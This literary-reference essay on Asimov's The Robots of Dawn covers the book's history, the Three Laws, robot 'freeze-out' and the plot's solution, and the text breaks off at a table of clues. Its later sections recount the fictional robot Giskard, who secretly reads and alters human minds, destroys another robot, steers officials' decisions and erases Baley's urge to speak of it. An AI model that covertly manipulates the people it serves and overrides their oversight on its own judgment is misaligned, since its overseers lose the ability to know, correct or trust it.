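# Isaac Asimov's novel The Robots of Dawn (1983)

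## What is The Robots of Dawn, and what is at stake on Aurora?

*The Robots of Dawn*, by Isaac Asimov, is a science fiction detective novel that Doubleday published in October 1983. Its detective, Elijah Baley, a policeman in the New York of a distant future, travels to the planet Aurora, where somebody has destroyed the mind of a robot that could pass for human. Suspicion falls on the robot's maker, Han Fastolfe. He is also Earth's most powerful friend on Aurora, and his disgrace would probably shut Earth's people out of the rest of the Galaxy. Baley settles the case publicly with one explanation, then learns privately that another robot, Giskard, did it.

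The book is the third novel about Baley and his robot partner, Daneel Olivaw, after *The Caves of Steel* (1954) and *The Naked Sun* (1957). The reviewer for the crime fiction site Criminal Element thought newcomers should start with *The Caves of Steel* for the sake of Baley and Daneel's friendship. Readers need only a little background to follow the plot, most of it about robots.

### A sequel after 26 years

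The series began with a conversation in April 1952, when Horace Gold, the editor of *Galaxy* magazine, suggested a murder story in which the detective has a robot for a partner and will lose his job to it if he fails. Asimov liked the idea, partly because John Campbell, the editor who had bought most of his early robot stories, used to say that a science fiction mystery was a contradiction in terms, because the writer could always invent technology to rescue the detective. Asimov, who tells this story in his 1983 introduction to *The Naked Sun* (1957), set out to write one that did not cheat. The same ambition explains much of *The Robots of Dawn*, where the characters discuss at length what a robot can and cannot do.

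*The Caves of Steel* is set on Earth, which has many people and few robots, and *The Naked Sun* on Solaria, which has few people and many robots. Asimov planned a third book, set on Aurora, with a more even balance of humans and robots and more romance. He began it in July 1958 under the title *The Bounds of Infinity* and gave up after four chapters. He said he could not handle the romance or get the mixture of humans and robots right. Readers kept asking for the book in letters and at conventions for the next 25 years, and a short story about Baley and Daneel that he gave them in 1972, "Mirror Image", did not satisfy them. Asimov writes that the novel he delivered to Doubleday in March 1983 has nothing to do with the abandoned one, though it kept the setting and, as it turned out, the romance.

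By then he was a bestselling novelist again. *Foundation's Edge*, a late addition to his Foundation books about the fall and rebuilding of a galactic empire, had come out in 1982 and was fifth in The New York Times' *Best Seller List* (1982) for 21 November. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing *The Robots of Dawn*, expected that success to bring readers to the new Baley novel too, and it did. The novel was number 12 on the *New York Times* hardcover list for 12 February 1984, its thirteenth week there, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Best Sellers* (1984), an online archive of the lists. The University of Virginia's tables of annual American bestsellers rank it twelfth in fiction for 1983, the same rank as *Foundation's Edge* the year before and two places above Norman Mailer's *Ancient Evenings*.

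*The Robots of Dawn* was a finalist for the 1984 Hugo Award for Best Novel, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on, but lost to David Brin's *Startide Rising* (Hugo Awards, *1984 Hugo Awards*). It received 75 nominating votes to Brin's 137, and no other finalist received more than 55 (Fancyclopedia, *1984 Best Novel Hugo*). *Startide Rising* also won the Locus Award for best science fiction novel, and the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1984* lists *The Robots of Dawn* second.

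Critics were less sure. Kirkus Reviews found the detection "talky" and sometimes implausible, and the book less inventive than the two 1950s novels. James Gunn (2023), in *The Robots of Dawn by Isaac Asimov*, wrongly calls it more than twice the length of its two predecessors put together. The 1984 Ballantine paperback has 398 pages, according to ECU Libraries' entry for *The robots of dawn*. The same publisher's paperbacks of the earlier novels have 268 and 270, according to the listing in Author Wars' *Introduction*, so together they are 140 pages longer than the sequel. Twice the length of one predecessor would be about right, since Penguin Random House's audiobook of *The Robots of Dawn* lasts 944 minutes and its *The Caves of Steel* 464.

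Asimov dedicated the novel to Marvin Minsky and Joseph Engelberger, as embodiments of the theory and the practice of robotics. Minsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Engelberger's company, Unimation, made the first industrial robots.

### The Three Laws and the positronic brain

When Asimov began to write about robots, in 1939, most stories about them followed *Frankenstein* or Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which gave the world the word "robot" and in which the robots wipe out humanity. He found the moral tiresome. A robot, he thought, was a piece of engineering, and engineers build safeguards into dangerous things. In December 1940 he and Campbell began to put those safeguards into words, and the finished Three Laws of Robotics appeared in his story "Runaround" in March 1942. In slightly simpler words, they are:

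1. A robot must not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must do what human beings tell it to do, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must keep itself safe, unless that would break either of the other two Laws.

The Laws are part of the positronic brain, the fictional artificial brain of every robot in these books. They act as competing forces, which Asimov's roboticists call potentials. Danger to a human creates one potential, an order creates another, and a threat to the robot creates a third, and the robot acts on the strongest. A firm order creates a stronger potential than a casual one.

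Asimov shows the mechanism at work in chapter 1, when a messenger robot, R. Geronimo (the R. stands for "robot"), comes to fetch Baley to police headquarters on his afternoon off. Baley orders it to go back without him. The robot turns to leave, turns round again, and then stays stuck on one spot, shaking, because it has two contradictory orders of nearly equal strength and the Second Law requires it to obey both. People on Earth call this condition robot-block, or roblock. The original order proves slightly stronger, and Geronimo continues its message in a slurred voice. Baley considers repeating his own order more forcefully, but that would damage the robot's brain, and the repair might cost him a year's pay. He withdraws the order, and the robot's voice clears at once.

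It is a comic scene, and also a fair warning to the reader that a person can hurt a robot badly with words alone.

### Earth and the Spacers

Baley's Earth is a planet of enclosed Cities that lie under domes and reach a mile underground. Their inhabitants put up with crowding and the rationing of nearly every comfort. A person's official rating determines his privileges, and Baley's C-7 rating gets him a free afternoon each week, among other privileges. Almost nobody goes outside. Robots run the farms and mines on the surface, and City people dislike robots so much that a single accident with a robot-driven car could set off a riot.

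Generations of life in enclosed Cities have left Earth's people terrified of open space. Baley has the fear as badly as anyone, and at 45 he is trying to train himself out of it. When the novel opens, he is standing under a tree while a group of volunteers hoe a field nearby. The tree comforts him because it is something like a wall and a ceiling. The group comes out once a week to practise for life on another planet. Baley started it with his son Bentley, now 19, and at first could not walk as far as the field without turning back. He can now manage a couple of hours outside, after which, his son says, he goes home and lies down in the dark. He is proud of his progress but still relieved every time the City wall closes behind him.

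The Spacers, the other branch of humanity, descend from people who left Earth centuries earlier and settled fifty planets, of which Aurora is the largest and strongest. They live for centuries, and Fastolfe, at 165, is at the height of his career. Their worlds are rich and thinly populated, and robots do nearly all the work. Spacers regard Earth's people as short-lived carriers of disease. EBSCO's *The Caves of Steel and The Naked Sun by Isaac Asimov* explains that the Spacers forbid immigration from Earth. Earth's people also cannot settle elsewhere without Spacer help. In chapter 1, Baley tells his son Bentley that Earth's government will not let the volunteers leave unless Aurora agrees, and that only the Spacers could supply the ships and technical help. Bentley wonders why the Spacers would help.

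### The people and robots of the case

Baley is famous, rather to his embarrassment. Two years earlier he solved a murder on Solaria, and Earth's government had the case made into a broadcast drama, over his protests, to improve the planet's standing with the Spacers. He is stubborn and short-tempered, and he investigates by accusing people to see what they reveal.

Daneel Olivaw, Baley's partner on Earth and Solaria, is a humaniform robot, one that looks and behaves almost exactly like a human being. Baley thinks of him as a friend. The only other humaniform robot when the story begins is Jander Panell, whose mind somebody has destroyed. Giskard Reventlov, an older robot with a plain metallic body, serves in Fastolfe's household. Baley at first considers him the lesser of his two robot companions.

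Han Fastolfe, who designed all three robots, is Aurora's best theoretical roboticist and leads its pro-Earth political faction. His chief political rival, Kelden Amadiro, heads the Robotics Institute, which opposes Fastolfe. Fastolfe's estranged daughter, Vasilia Aliena, is also a roboticist and has joined the institute. Gladia Delmarre, the widow from the Solarian murder case, has since moved to Aurora. Fastolfe lent her Jander, and she came to think of the robot as her husband. Santirix Gremionis, who designs hair and clothes, has offered himself as a lover to both Vasilia and Gladia and persisted after they refused, which Aurorans consider disgraceful.

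### Who is to have the Galaxy?

The Spacers settled fifty worlds, a tiny share of the Galaxy, and stopped expanding long ago. Fastolfe and Amadiro both want the expansion to start again, but they agree that Aurorans make poor pioneers. Aurorans can look forward to centuries of comfort among obedient robots, so they have a great deal to lose by settling an undeveloped planet.

Fastolfe's solution is to let Earth's people settle the new worlds. Their lives are short and cramped, so they have less to give up and more to gain, and he holds that all human beings have a right to the Galaxy. Aurorans call this position Humanist. Amadiro belongs with the Globalists, who want Aurora alone to settle the new worlds. He plans to send humaniform robots ahead to build everything, and to let Aurorans move in when the work is done. Ordinary robots could do the construction, but Amadiro reasons that robots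 which live as humans do will build a world that suits humans. Fastolfe's side considers this the worst feature of the plan, because such robots would build one copy of Aurora after another, and the people who moved in would have met no difficulty and learned nothing. Kirkus Reviews describes the prospect as "cultural stagnation".

The plan also has a practical flaw, because nobody at the Robotics Institute can build a humaniform robot. Only Fastolfe knows how, and he keeps the designs to himself because sharing them would hand the Galaxy to his opponents. Amadiro can get the designs if Fastolfe falls from power and has to give them up.

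Jander's destruction matters because it could ruin Fastolfe and his faction politically. Fastolfe denies that he destroyed the robot, but he has also said, out of vanity, that no one else alive has the skill to do it. If Aurora's politicians believe only the second statement, Earth will lose its one influential advocate on the planet whose permission it needs, and Amadiro will gain the means to fill the empty worlds before any Earthman can reach them. The Kirkus reviewer complained that the novel has no "life-and-death issues". That is true of Jander's case alone, but it is an odd judgement on a quarrel over which part of the human race will have a future.

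Fastolfe asks for Baley because of his earlier cases. Baley has little choice about going and much to fear from failure. His success on Solaria embarrassed his superiors by exposing his own government's incompetence, and, as Criminal Element points out, they are well placed to make him take the blame if this case goes wrong. Rank determines how people eat and wash in his society, so failure threatens his family as well as his pride. He would also lose the chance of emigration from Earth that he has been working in a field to prepare for. Baley does not really expect to emigrate himself, because his wife Jessie will not step outside the City. The volunteers who might go are mostly in their teens, like his son.

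## How can a robot's mind be killed, and is that murder?

Baley knows little about the case when he boards the ship to Aurora, and in chapter 2 he asks Daneel how anyone could destroy a robot. He first suggests a heavy blow. Daneel rules that out because a robot has a metal skeleton and quicker reflexes than any human, and an Auroran robot can restrain an attacker without hurting him. Baley then suggests ordering a robot to crush its own skull. That could work on Earth, where obedience easily outweighs self-protection, but the Spacers build their more valuable robots with a stronger Third Law. An Auroran robot would question the order and demand a very good reason for it. Finally, Baley suggests blackmail, in which someone swears that he will die unless the robot destroys itself. Daneel replies that the robot would want clear evidence of the danger.

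In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part study for the magazine *IEEE Computer*, the information systems researcher Roger Clarke (1993) treats the stories as a long thought experiment about controlling machines by rules. He cites the stronger Third Law as one of the complications that Asimov's later novels added. The force of the Laws varies with a robot's programming, experience and earlier instructions, although their wording looks absolute.

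With physical attack excluded, Baley concludes that somebody or something damaged Jander's mind.

### Two orders of equal strength

Geronimo, the messenger robot that stood shaking between two orders in chapter 1 of the novel, had a mild case of what destroyed Jander. Roboticists call its condition "an equipotential of contradiction on the second level", a near-tie between two Second Law potentials. Suppose Baley had strengthened his own order until it matched the one from headquarters exactly:

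1. The order from headquarters creates a potential to stay and deliver the message.
2. Baley's order creates a potential to leave without delivering it.
3. While either potential is ahead, even slightly, the robot can act on it, though it trembles and slurs its words.
4. When the two are equal, the robot has nothing to act on. Standing still does not help, because it disobeys both orders, so neither potential goes away.
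5. The brain locks.

Baley calls this roblock, but Daneel advises him to say "mental freeze-out" on Aurora, where people do not use the Earth word. The condition varies in severity, and Jander's case was total and irreversible.

Balanced potentials do not always stop a robot from moving. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, without telling him that their lives depend on it, so its potential is weak. Speedy is an expensive model with a strengthened Third Law, and something near the pool could destroy him. Asimov gives no equation, but we can give the order a constant strength *O* and the danger a strength *D*(*r*) that grows as Speedy's distance *r* from the pool shrinks. Speedy advances where *O* is greater than *D*(*r*) and retreats where *O* is smaller, so he ends up circling the pool at the distance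 where the two are equal, babbling like a drunk. Clarke compares him to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay in an old philosophical puzzle.

One of the engineers, Powell, rescues Speedy by walking out into the deadly sunlight. The danger to a human creates a First Law potential that outweighs the other two, so Speedy recovers and saves him. This remedy works only when the conflict is between the lower Laws. If both sides of the conflict come from the First Law, no higher Law can resolve it.

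### The robot that Susan Calvin destroyed

Asimov had written that case the year before, in "Liar!". A manufacturing accident has produced a robot, Herbie, who can read minds. Herbie can see that words hurt people, and he takes the First Law to forbid such harm, so he tells everyone what they want to hear. He falsely assures Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that the colleague she secretly loves is in love with her. He also lies to the mathematician Bogert, telling him that the director, Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him.

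When the lies come out, Lanning and Bogert still want Herbie to tell them what went wrong in his manufacture. Calvin points out to him that they want the answer but would be humiliated to get it from a machine, so he will hurt them whether he tells them or not. She repeats the dilemma over and over while Herbie begs her to stop, until he screams and collapses. She tells the others that he is not dead, only insane, and that they can scrap him.

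Calvin knew what she was doing, and she did it because he had humiliated her. Her act is the closest parallel in Asimov's earlier robot stories to the crime on Aurora. Calvin is a legend by Baley's time, and the novel links the two cases when Fastolfe uses the tale of the mind-reading robot to explain freeze-out. Criminal Element cites the mention of Calvin as one of the places where Asimov begins to join his separate books into a single history.

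### Why it should not have worked on Jander

Fastolfe argues that an advanced robot would have survived the dilemma in the legend. Herbie knew only that both courses did harm. A more advanced robot would compare how much harm each would do, and it would have rules for close cases. Clarke quotes two of these rules from the novel: harm done by acting generally counts for more than harm done by failing to act, and a robot should generally prefer truth to untruth if the harm is about equal either way.

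In the remaining case, an exact tie, Fastolfe says the robot picks one course "in a completely unpredictable way" and then follows it without question. It must not reconsider, because weighing the options again would produce the same tie. Clarke suggests instead that a deadlocked robot might change something arbitrarily, such as its position, and then re-evaluate. This would not have helped Speedy, who needed to choose one course and stick to it. One step towards the pool makes the danger stronger than the order and pushes him back out, and one step away lets the order pull him in again.

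Clarke mentions a drawback of random choice when he discusses how people lose control of robots. An owner cannot fully predict the behaviour of a machine that can make arbitrary decisions.

No robot is completely safe, because there is always some way to set up a contradiction in its brain, however subtle the brain is. Fastolfe calls this a fundamental truth of mathematics. (Clarke's reference list correctly attributes this remark to *The Robots of Dawn*, but he prints it as if it directly followed the description of Geronimo.) Better design makes the contradiction harder to find. Calvin only had to know that Herbie could not bear to hurt people. Jander's destroyer needed a dilemma that neither weighing harms nor choosing at random could resolve, and finding one would take a detailed understanding of Jander's particular brain.

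### The case against Fastolfe

Only Fastolfe is known to have that understanding, and his enemies hardly need to add anything to what he says himself. Their argument goes like this:

1. Jander suffered a complete mental freeze-out.
2. Either it happened spontaneously or somebody caused it.
3. A spontaneous freeze-out is extremely unlikely.
4. Only Fastolfe has the skill to cause one in a humaniform brain and leave no trace.
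5. Therefore Fastolfe almost certainly did it.

Fastolfe accepts the first four steps but denies the fifth. He thinks Jander's brain failed by chance, though Criminal Element notes that he quickly admits this is improbable. Daneel tells Baley that roboticists consider the odds of such a failure infinitesimally small, and that he has never felt anything close to a freeze-out himself.

The improbability of an accident is weaker evidence against Fastolfe than it seems, because it is also improbable that he destroyed Jander himself. If, to use invented figures, a spontaneous freeze-out had one chance in a million and a man in Fastolfe's position had one chance in ten million of wrecking his own masterpiece and his own policy, an accident would be ten times more likely. His enemies need a motive to change those odds, and on the face of it he had every reason to keep Jander working.

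His behaviour also fits his story fairly well, though it is consistent with guilt too. He has sent Daneel, the only humaniform robot left, away from Aurora for more than a week, and he worries about some other mishap but does not seriously expect a second freeze-out. He would expect one if he believed that a skilled enemy had frozen Jander, but not if he had done it himself.

The fourth premise is the most open to attack. When Baley proposes a list of everyone on Aurora with the necessary skill, Daneel tells him that the longest list anyone has suggested contains one name, and that it is based on Fastolfe's own opinion. So the premise depends heavily on the judgement of the accused, who is proud of his work. Fastolfe's enemies accept his claim that nobody else could have done it but reject his denial that he did. Their position is not absurd, since people rarely invent evidence against themselves,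 but vanity is one reason they do. Baley realises that there is no point in asking Daneel whether Fastolfe is lying or mistaken, because Fastolfe programmed him.

Even an honest and modest expert could be wrong about being the only person with the skill to cause the freeze-out, because Fastolfe's claim assumes that no one else has learned what he knows. The claim also covers only human beings. Baley proposes a list of skilled humans because he infers that a human being must have set up the freeze-out deliberately. Daneel is more careful when asked earlier whether the killer's identity is unknown. He agrees, on the supposition that a human being was responsible, but Baley does not follow this up.

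The second premise also has a gap. Somebody might have frozen Jander's brain by accident while trying to do something else to it, and nobody has yet asked whether that would require Fastolfe's level of skill.

### A word for the crime

Baley and Daneel also have to decide what to call the destruction of a robot's mind. In chapter 2 Baley calls it killing, and Daneel objects that the word applies to living things. When Baley asks whether he is alive, Daneel answers, with some emphasis, "I function". Baley says that if a squirrel, an insect or a blade of grass is alive, then Daneel may as well be, and Daneel agrees to take his word for it.

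Daneel's agreement doesn't establish much, because Baley has just said that people may define words however they find convenient, and a robot is poorly placed to argue with a human who asks to be believed. The harder question is whether destroying a robot is murder. Baley reasons that if it were, the punishment should be the same as for murdering a human, and he doubts that it would be. He therefore suggests "roboticide", modelled on "homicide", which lets them discuss a deliberate killing without settling whether the victim counted as a person. Daneel points out that the word has no verb, since nobody "homicides" anyone, and still maintains that people break or destroy artefacts rather than kill them. Baley says that he will use "kill" anyway, and that somebody killed Jander.

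Aurorans drop the "R." from robots' names, call a robot "he" or "she", and consider Earth's habit of addressing one as "boy" crude. Yet in this exchange, a robot they programmed with these manners resists using the same word for the end of a robot and the end of a human. Baley concludes that the courtesy is superficial, and that Aurorans are as sure as Earth's people that robots are inferior machines.

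Daneel does not know Aurora's penalty for destroying a robot, because as far as he knows it has never happened before. The penalty for murdering a human, he says, is psychic probing, followed by the construction of a new personality. Aurorans hold that the structure of the mind committed the crime, so they remove that structure and leave the body alive. Baley suspects that they would not do this to anyone for destroying a robot, and he is probably right. Their position is awkward, though, because if a person is the structure of a mind, then somebody has done to Jander, whose body is undamaged, most of what Aurora does to its murderers. The Aurorans could reply that a robot's mind was never a person's mind, but they would have to argue for that, and the manners they have adopted make the argument embarrassing.

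If Jander was only property, an outsider who destroyed him wronged only his owner, Fastolfe, and if Fastolfe did it himself, he wronged nobody. The danger to Fastolfe is political disgrace. Aurorans are much quicker to see an offence against a human being. When Baley questions Gremionis, the designer who has been pursuing Gladia, about Jander's destruction, Gremionis reports him to the head of the government for slander.

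### Gladia's husband

Only Gladia experiences the loss as a bereavement. In chapter 6 she tells Baley that Jander was her lover and that she thought of him as her husband. On her native Solaria, people can hardly stand to be in the same room, and sex was an unpleasant duty. On Aurora sex is so casual that she found it meant nothing. Jander paid attention to her. She has kept her grief to herself because no native Auroran would think of a robot as a husband. HarperVoyager's page for *The Robots of Dawn* describes Jander in one sentence as murdered, as Gladia's property and as her lover. He was not her property, because Fastolfe had only lent him to her, but the book also treats him as both a person and a possession.

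Neither Gladia's loss nor Jander's tenderness towards her can show that anyone wronged him. Her loss would be real even if he had felt nothing, and the First Law could explain his tenderness. When Baley hugs Daneel on the ship, he realises with some embarrassment that the robot may be putting up with it because the First Law forbids him to disappoint a human being. Clarke uses the same passage to show how broad "harm" becomes once it includes feelings. Jander was bound by the same Law, so if a refusal would have hurt Gladia, he could not easily have refused her, and he would have behaved like a devoted husband whether or not he felt any devotion.

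Daneel says that seeing Baley makes his thoughts flow more easily and the pull of gravity seem less insistent, and he supposes that this roughly corresponds to what a human feels when pleased. He also says that, even apart from his programming, losing his own existence would seem trivial to him compared with saving Baley's. These would be odd things for a mere appliance to say, but a robot built to get on with people might say them, and Baley cannot check whether they are true. Baley still finds that he would risk his own life for Daneel, and this horrifies him.

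Jander had the same designer and the same kind of brain as Daneel, so whatever is true of Daneel was probably true of him. The Third Law gave him a drive to preserve himself, which could be seen either as an interest in staying alive or as protection for an expensive piece of equipment, the reason Speedy's makers strengthened it. Asimov does not choose between these interpretations. Somebody has destroyed Jander before the story begins, so he never speaks for himself, and the reader learns about him only from people who owned him, loved him or wanted to use him.

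## Who destroyed Jander, and how does Baley find out?

About fifty hours after landing on Aurora, Baley has to explain Jander's destruction to the head of its government. By then he has interviewed four people closely connected with the case. None has told him who did it, but they have given him small facts that mean little until he puts them together.

### Four interviews

Gladia has never told an Auroran that she thought of Jander as her husband. To marry on Aurora, a couple must sign a declaration that they will have children if permitted, so a robot husband would be absurd as well as illegal. Even Fastolfe suspected only that she used Jander for sex. She confides in Baley partly because an Earthman will know what she means. Walking back to Fastolfe's house, Baley asks Daneel whether he had any contact with Jander while Jander lived with Gladia, and Daneel says no. Baley turns to ask Giskard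 the same question, but for some reason never does.

Baley next meets Vasilia, who supplies the motive missing from the case against her father, Fastolfe. She calls him a monster who would do anything for psychohistory, his imagined science of predicting human behaviour, and says he would have destroyed Jander just to observe Gladia's reaction. But her hatred of him makes her a poor witness. She is fond only of Giskard, who was her nurse, and she wants him back. She also mentions that as a girl learning robotics she experimented with Giskard's programming, while Fastolfe supervised from a distance.

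Gremionis denies everything. Baley questions him by "making wild accusations in a tiresome effort to develop data", as Kirkus Reviews put it, and this leads to the complaint of slander. But Baley also learns that Gremionis used to take Gladia for long walks while Jander stayed at home, and that Vasilia had encouraged him to court Gladia. Gremionis doesn't realise that Vasilia influenced him until Baley asks him about it directly.

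Amadiro, the last of the four, is charming. He explains his plans for the Galaxy, shows Baley round the Robotics Institute and invites him to stay for dinner. According to the reader-written site TV Tropes, Baley asks how a colony of robots living exactly as humans do would differ from a human one, and Amadiro answers that he would still prefer a Galaxy of Auroran robots to a Galaxy of Earthmen. He talks too long and too carelessly, and at one point he refers to Jander as Gladia's husband, which Baley doesn't question.

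### The airfoil and the storm

A thunderstorm is breaking when Baley leaves the Institute. His airfoil, a hovering car, soon loses power, and Giskard reports that somebody has sabotaged it. Baley is already ill with fear of open spaces, but he suspects that Amadiro wants to capture Daneel, the only humaniform robot left, so he orders both robots to escape without him.

A group of robots arrives and asks where Daneel and Giskard are. Only afterwards do they ask Baley whether he is unwell. He says he is fine, which removes their reason to stay with him, and sends them off in the wrong direction. The First Law should make a robot attend to a sick human before anything else, so Baley infers that somebody must have given them a very forceful order to find his companions.

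Baley leaves the car, walks into the storm and collapses. Giskard and Gladia find him and take him to her house. Dave Langford, reviewing the novel for the games magazine *White Dwarf* in May 1984, joked that its most physically exciting moment is Baley getting caught in the rain, though he thought Baley's agoraphobia made the scene work.

### The case before the Chairman

The next day, Baley meets Fastolfe, Amadiro and Rutilan Horder, the Chairman of Aurora's legislature. According to Fandom's *The Robots of Dawn*, a political dispute once brought the planet close to civil war, and Aurorans now settle their disagreements before they vote. The bad-tempered Chairman has few formal powers, but in practice the votes go where he recommends, so he is the only person Baley needs to convince.

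In chapter 18 the Chairman first dismisses Jander's destruction as a property matter for the civil courts. He wants Fastolfe or Amadiro to give way on who settles the Galaxy. Neither will, and Amadiro intends to use Jander's destruction to win. He accuses Fastolfe of destroying the robot to make humaniform robots look unreliable and so wreck the Globalist plan. This is a better motive than the one Vasilia suggests, since it gives Fastolfe a political reason to destroy his own masterpiece.

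Baley starts with the airfoil, but Amadiro points out that no technician has inspected the car, that Giskard belongs to Fastolfe, and that the only witness to the pursuing robots was a terrified man who may have imagined them. The Chairman goes out for a few minutes to think, then comes back and tells Baley that he is probably wasting everyone's time. He asks what reason Amadiro could have had.

Baley answers that Amadiro's plan needs humaniform robots and that his Institute cannot make them. He dares Amadiro to let a committee of legislators inspect the Institute, and Amadiro has to admit that it has no prospect of making any. Fastolfe will never share the design, but a skilled roboticist who questioned a humaniform robot for long enough could work it out from the robot's responses. Fastolfe, to his embarrassment, has never thought of this. The Chairman finds the argument interesting but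 insufficient.

Then Baley asks how Amadiro knew that Jander was Gladia's husband.

Amadiro looks horrified. He says he might have heard it from someone but cannot remember whom. Baley offers to question everyone on any list Amadiro draws up, and mentions that Giskard can repeat the whole conversation at the Institute in both men's voices. He adds that Jander, at least, certainly knew, and asks whether Amadiro will state for the record that he never spoke to Jander while the robot lived with Gladia. Amadiro opens his mouth twice but says nothing.

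Drawing on what he learned from Vasilia and Gremionis, Baley argues that Fastolfe's household was too well guarded for anyone to question Daneel there, but that Jander was easier to reach. Gladia is not a roboticist, and her walks with Gremionis left Jander alone for hours. Amadiro could have questioned and tested him by trimensional viewing (communication by three-dimensional image), then removed the memory so that Jander could not tell her. When Jander froze, Amadiro needed Daneel to finish the work, so he set the trap with the airfoil. Baley ends by suggesting that the tests might have destroyed Jander by accident. Amadiro shouts that he did nothing to the robot that could have deactivated him. Fastolfe says he believes this, and that Amadiro has just admitted working on Jander.

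### What the argument proves

The word "husband" would not be enough by itself to show that Amadiro had talked to Jander. Gladia's other robots could have overheard it, and Aurorans pay so little attention to household robots that Gladia later tells Baley to think of them as chairs or curtains. Somebody could also have guessed her feelings from her behaviour, as Amadiro suggests. Amadiro's reaction is much stronger evidence. A man who had never spoken to Jander could have said so, and Amadiro's final outburst makes little sense unless he had been testing the robot. Giskard confirms in chapter 19 that he had.

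None of this shows that the tests caused the freeze-out. Amadiro had not finished with Jander, so he had reason to keep him working, and Fastolfe does not think Amadiro had the skill to destroy Jander deliberately. The tests could have destroyed him by accident, a possibility missing from the argument against Fastolfe. But Fastolfe will say only that they may have increased the chance of an accident, and Baley later reflects that the increased chance would still be tiny. Baley has shown the Chairman that Amadiro was secretly testing Jander and lying about it, and he leaves the Chairman to suspect that the tests destroyed Jander.

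This is enough for political purposes. Fastolfe had a narrow majority in the legislature before Jander's destruction, and Amadiro was about to take it from him. Fastolfe can now accuse Amadiro of destroying the robot and framing him for it. To spare Aurora that fight, the Chairman promises to bring the votes over to Fastolfe and urges Amadiro to accept defeat at once. Fastolfe proposes a treaty that would let Aurora, the other Spacer worlds and Earth all explore and settle the Galaxy. In return, he will join the Robotics Institute and share his knowledge of humaniform robots with it. Amadiro accepts, but asks to put his fears about the treaty on record. The Chairman thanks Baley without much warmth and advises Fastolfe to get him off the planet quickly.

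### "Yes, sir"

Baley does not enjoy his victory lunch. He thinks he ought to have lost, because the Chairman should have cut him short and Amadiro should have denied everything. The thought that "he" was there first also bothers him. It came to him as he was falling asleep, as he lost consciousness in the storm, and as he lay relaxed after making love to Gladia. Each time he forgot it once he was fully awake, but the third time Gladia heard him say it aloud and could repeat it to him.

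Fastolfe then remarks that Amadiro could have dismissed Baley as half mad throughout his stay. Annoyed, Baley replies that he lost control only in the storm, and perhaps for a moment or two on the ship. Saying this makes him remember what he had forgotten.

As the ship approached Aurora, Baley had looked at the planet through a viewer and frozen in panic, unable to make a sound. Daneel was in the cabin with him and Giskard was outside a closed door, yet Giskard reached him first and switched off the viewer. Daneel's reflexes are just as fast, as Fastolfe had demonstrated by pretending to hit Baley and letting Daneel stop him. Giskard must have known about the panic before anyone could see it.

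Baley doesn't tell Fastolfe this. He says goodbye to Gladia, tells her that nobody killed Jander, and on the way back asks Giskard to sit outside with him under a tree. He suggests that someone else may understand robotics as well as Fastolfe does. Giskard asks who, and Baley names Giskard himself. Baley then says that Giskard seems able to read minds, and the robot replies, "Yes, sir."

In Giskard's account, much of which Baley supplies, one of Vasilia's childhood experiments accidentally gave Giskard the ability to sense and influence minds. Neither she nor Fastolfe ever knew. Giskard knows exactly what she did, but he would refuse to tell Baley or Fastolfe because he judges that the knowledge would harm them. In any case, he would remove the wish to ask before anyone could put it into words, as he did when Baley failed to ask him about Jander.

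Giskard can read both robots and humans. His influence over people is limited, partly because the First Law forbids him to harm them. He could blur Baley's memory of the ship only slightly, which is why it kept returning. Amadiro's interest in Jander was so deep and complicated that removing it would have meant extensive work on a valuable human mind, with a risk of injury. Giskard let the tests continue for a long time while he considered what the First Law required, then decided to disable Jander instead.

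Giskard had the skill to destroy Jander because he had spent years reading Fastolfe's mind and had absorbed his theories. Giskard says his ability was merely an extension of Fastolfe's, so in a sense Fastolfe was still the only one who could have done it. Fastolfe was therefore right that no other human could have destroyed Jander, but everyone who reasoned from his claim forgot to consider robots. Asimov does not explain which contradiction Giskard set up in Jander's brain, a noticeable omission after so much discussion of how a freeze-out works.

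### Was Giskard protecting Fastolfe?

Summaries of the novel differ on why Giskard destroyed Jander. Gunn writes that he did it "to shield the robot's creator". Stoskopf (2019), in *The Robots of Dawn and Robots and Empire by Isaac Asimov*, instead emphasises that Giskard influenced people to bring Baley to Aurora and was secretly judging whether to help Earth settle new worlds. Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov* gives two aims, stopping Amadiro and getting Baley assigned to the case.

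Fandom is right, because in chapter 19 Giskard says that disabling Jander served both purposes at once. Gunn's version could be defended if shielding Fastolfe meant protecting the secret of his designs, but Giskard did not protect Fastolfe himself. He foresaw that suspicion would fall on Fastolfe, did not intend to confess to save him, and used his trouble as the excuse for summoning Baley, who would otherwise have had nothing to investigate.

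Stopping Amadiro seems to have decided the matter, since Giskard had been weighing the tests against the First Law. He wanted Baley for a different reason. He already agreed with Fastolfe that Earth's people should settle the Galaxy, but he had never examined the mind of one. He believed that Earth's people and the Aurorans both lived behind walls. Earth's walls were visible, so some of the people inside wanted to get out. The Aurorans did not try to escape because they could not see that their robots and long lives were walls. Giskard therefore nudged Gladia to suggest Baley, Fastolfe to propose him and the Chairman to agree.

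Giskard then tested Baley. Baley fears that Giskard must have led him to the solution, but Giskard says he put obstacles in the way. He let Baley become discouraged and pushed him to risk going outside so that he could study the result. Since Giskard was also the one who diagnosed the airfoil's sabotage, he may have had a part in it. Baley never asks him about this, though the pursuing robots still point to Amadiro.

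Satisfied with what he found, Giskard intends to prepare other robots like himself and to help people like Baley leave Earth. They will go without robots, which would only build new walls round them. Giskard has also come to suspect that statistical laws govern large human populations much as the Three Laws govern robots, and he has planted this idea, psychohistory, in Fastolfe's mind.

Baley promises to keep all this secret, but Giskard does not rely on the promise. He lets Baley remember the conversation and ensures that he will never feel an impulse to discuss it with anyone. Before Giskard does this, Baley asks him to make sure that nobody on Aurora mistreats Gladia and that she accepts Gremionis. Giskard agrees, and they shake hands.

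Giskard destroyed Jander to keep the humaniform design from Amadiro, but in the public settlement Fastolfe agrees to give it to Amadiro's Institute. Giskard has still gained time, because the Institute will get the design only after Earth has won its right to expand, and Fastolfe will be there to supervise.

### Does Asimov play fair?

In a fair mystery, the reader sees the evidence before the detective explains it. TV Tropes classes this one as fair, and most of the clues that identify Giskard do appear in plain view:

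| What the reader sees | What it means |
|---|---|
| Giskard reaches the panicking Baley before Daneel does | Giskard sensed the panic through a closed door |
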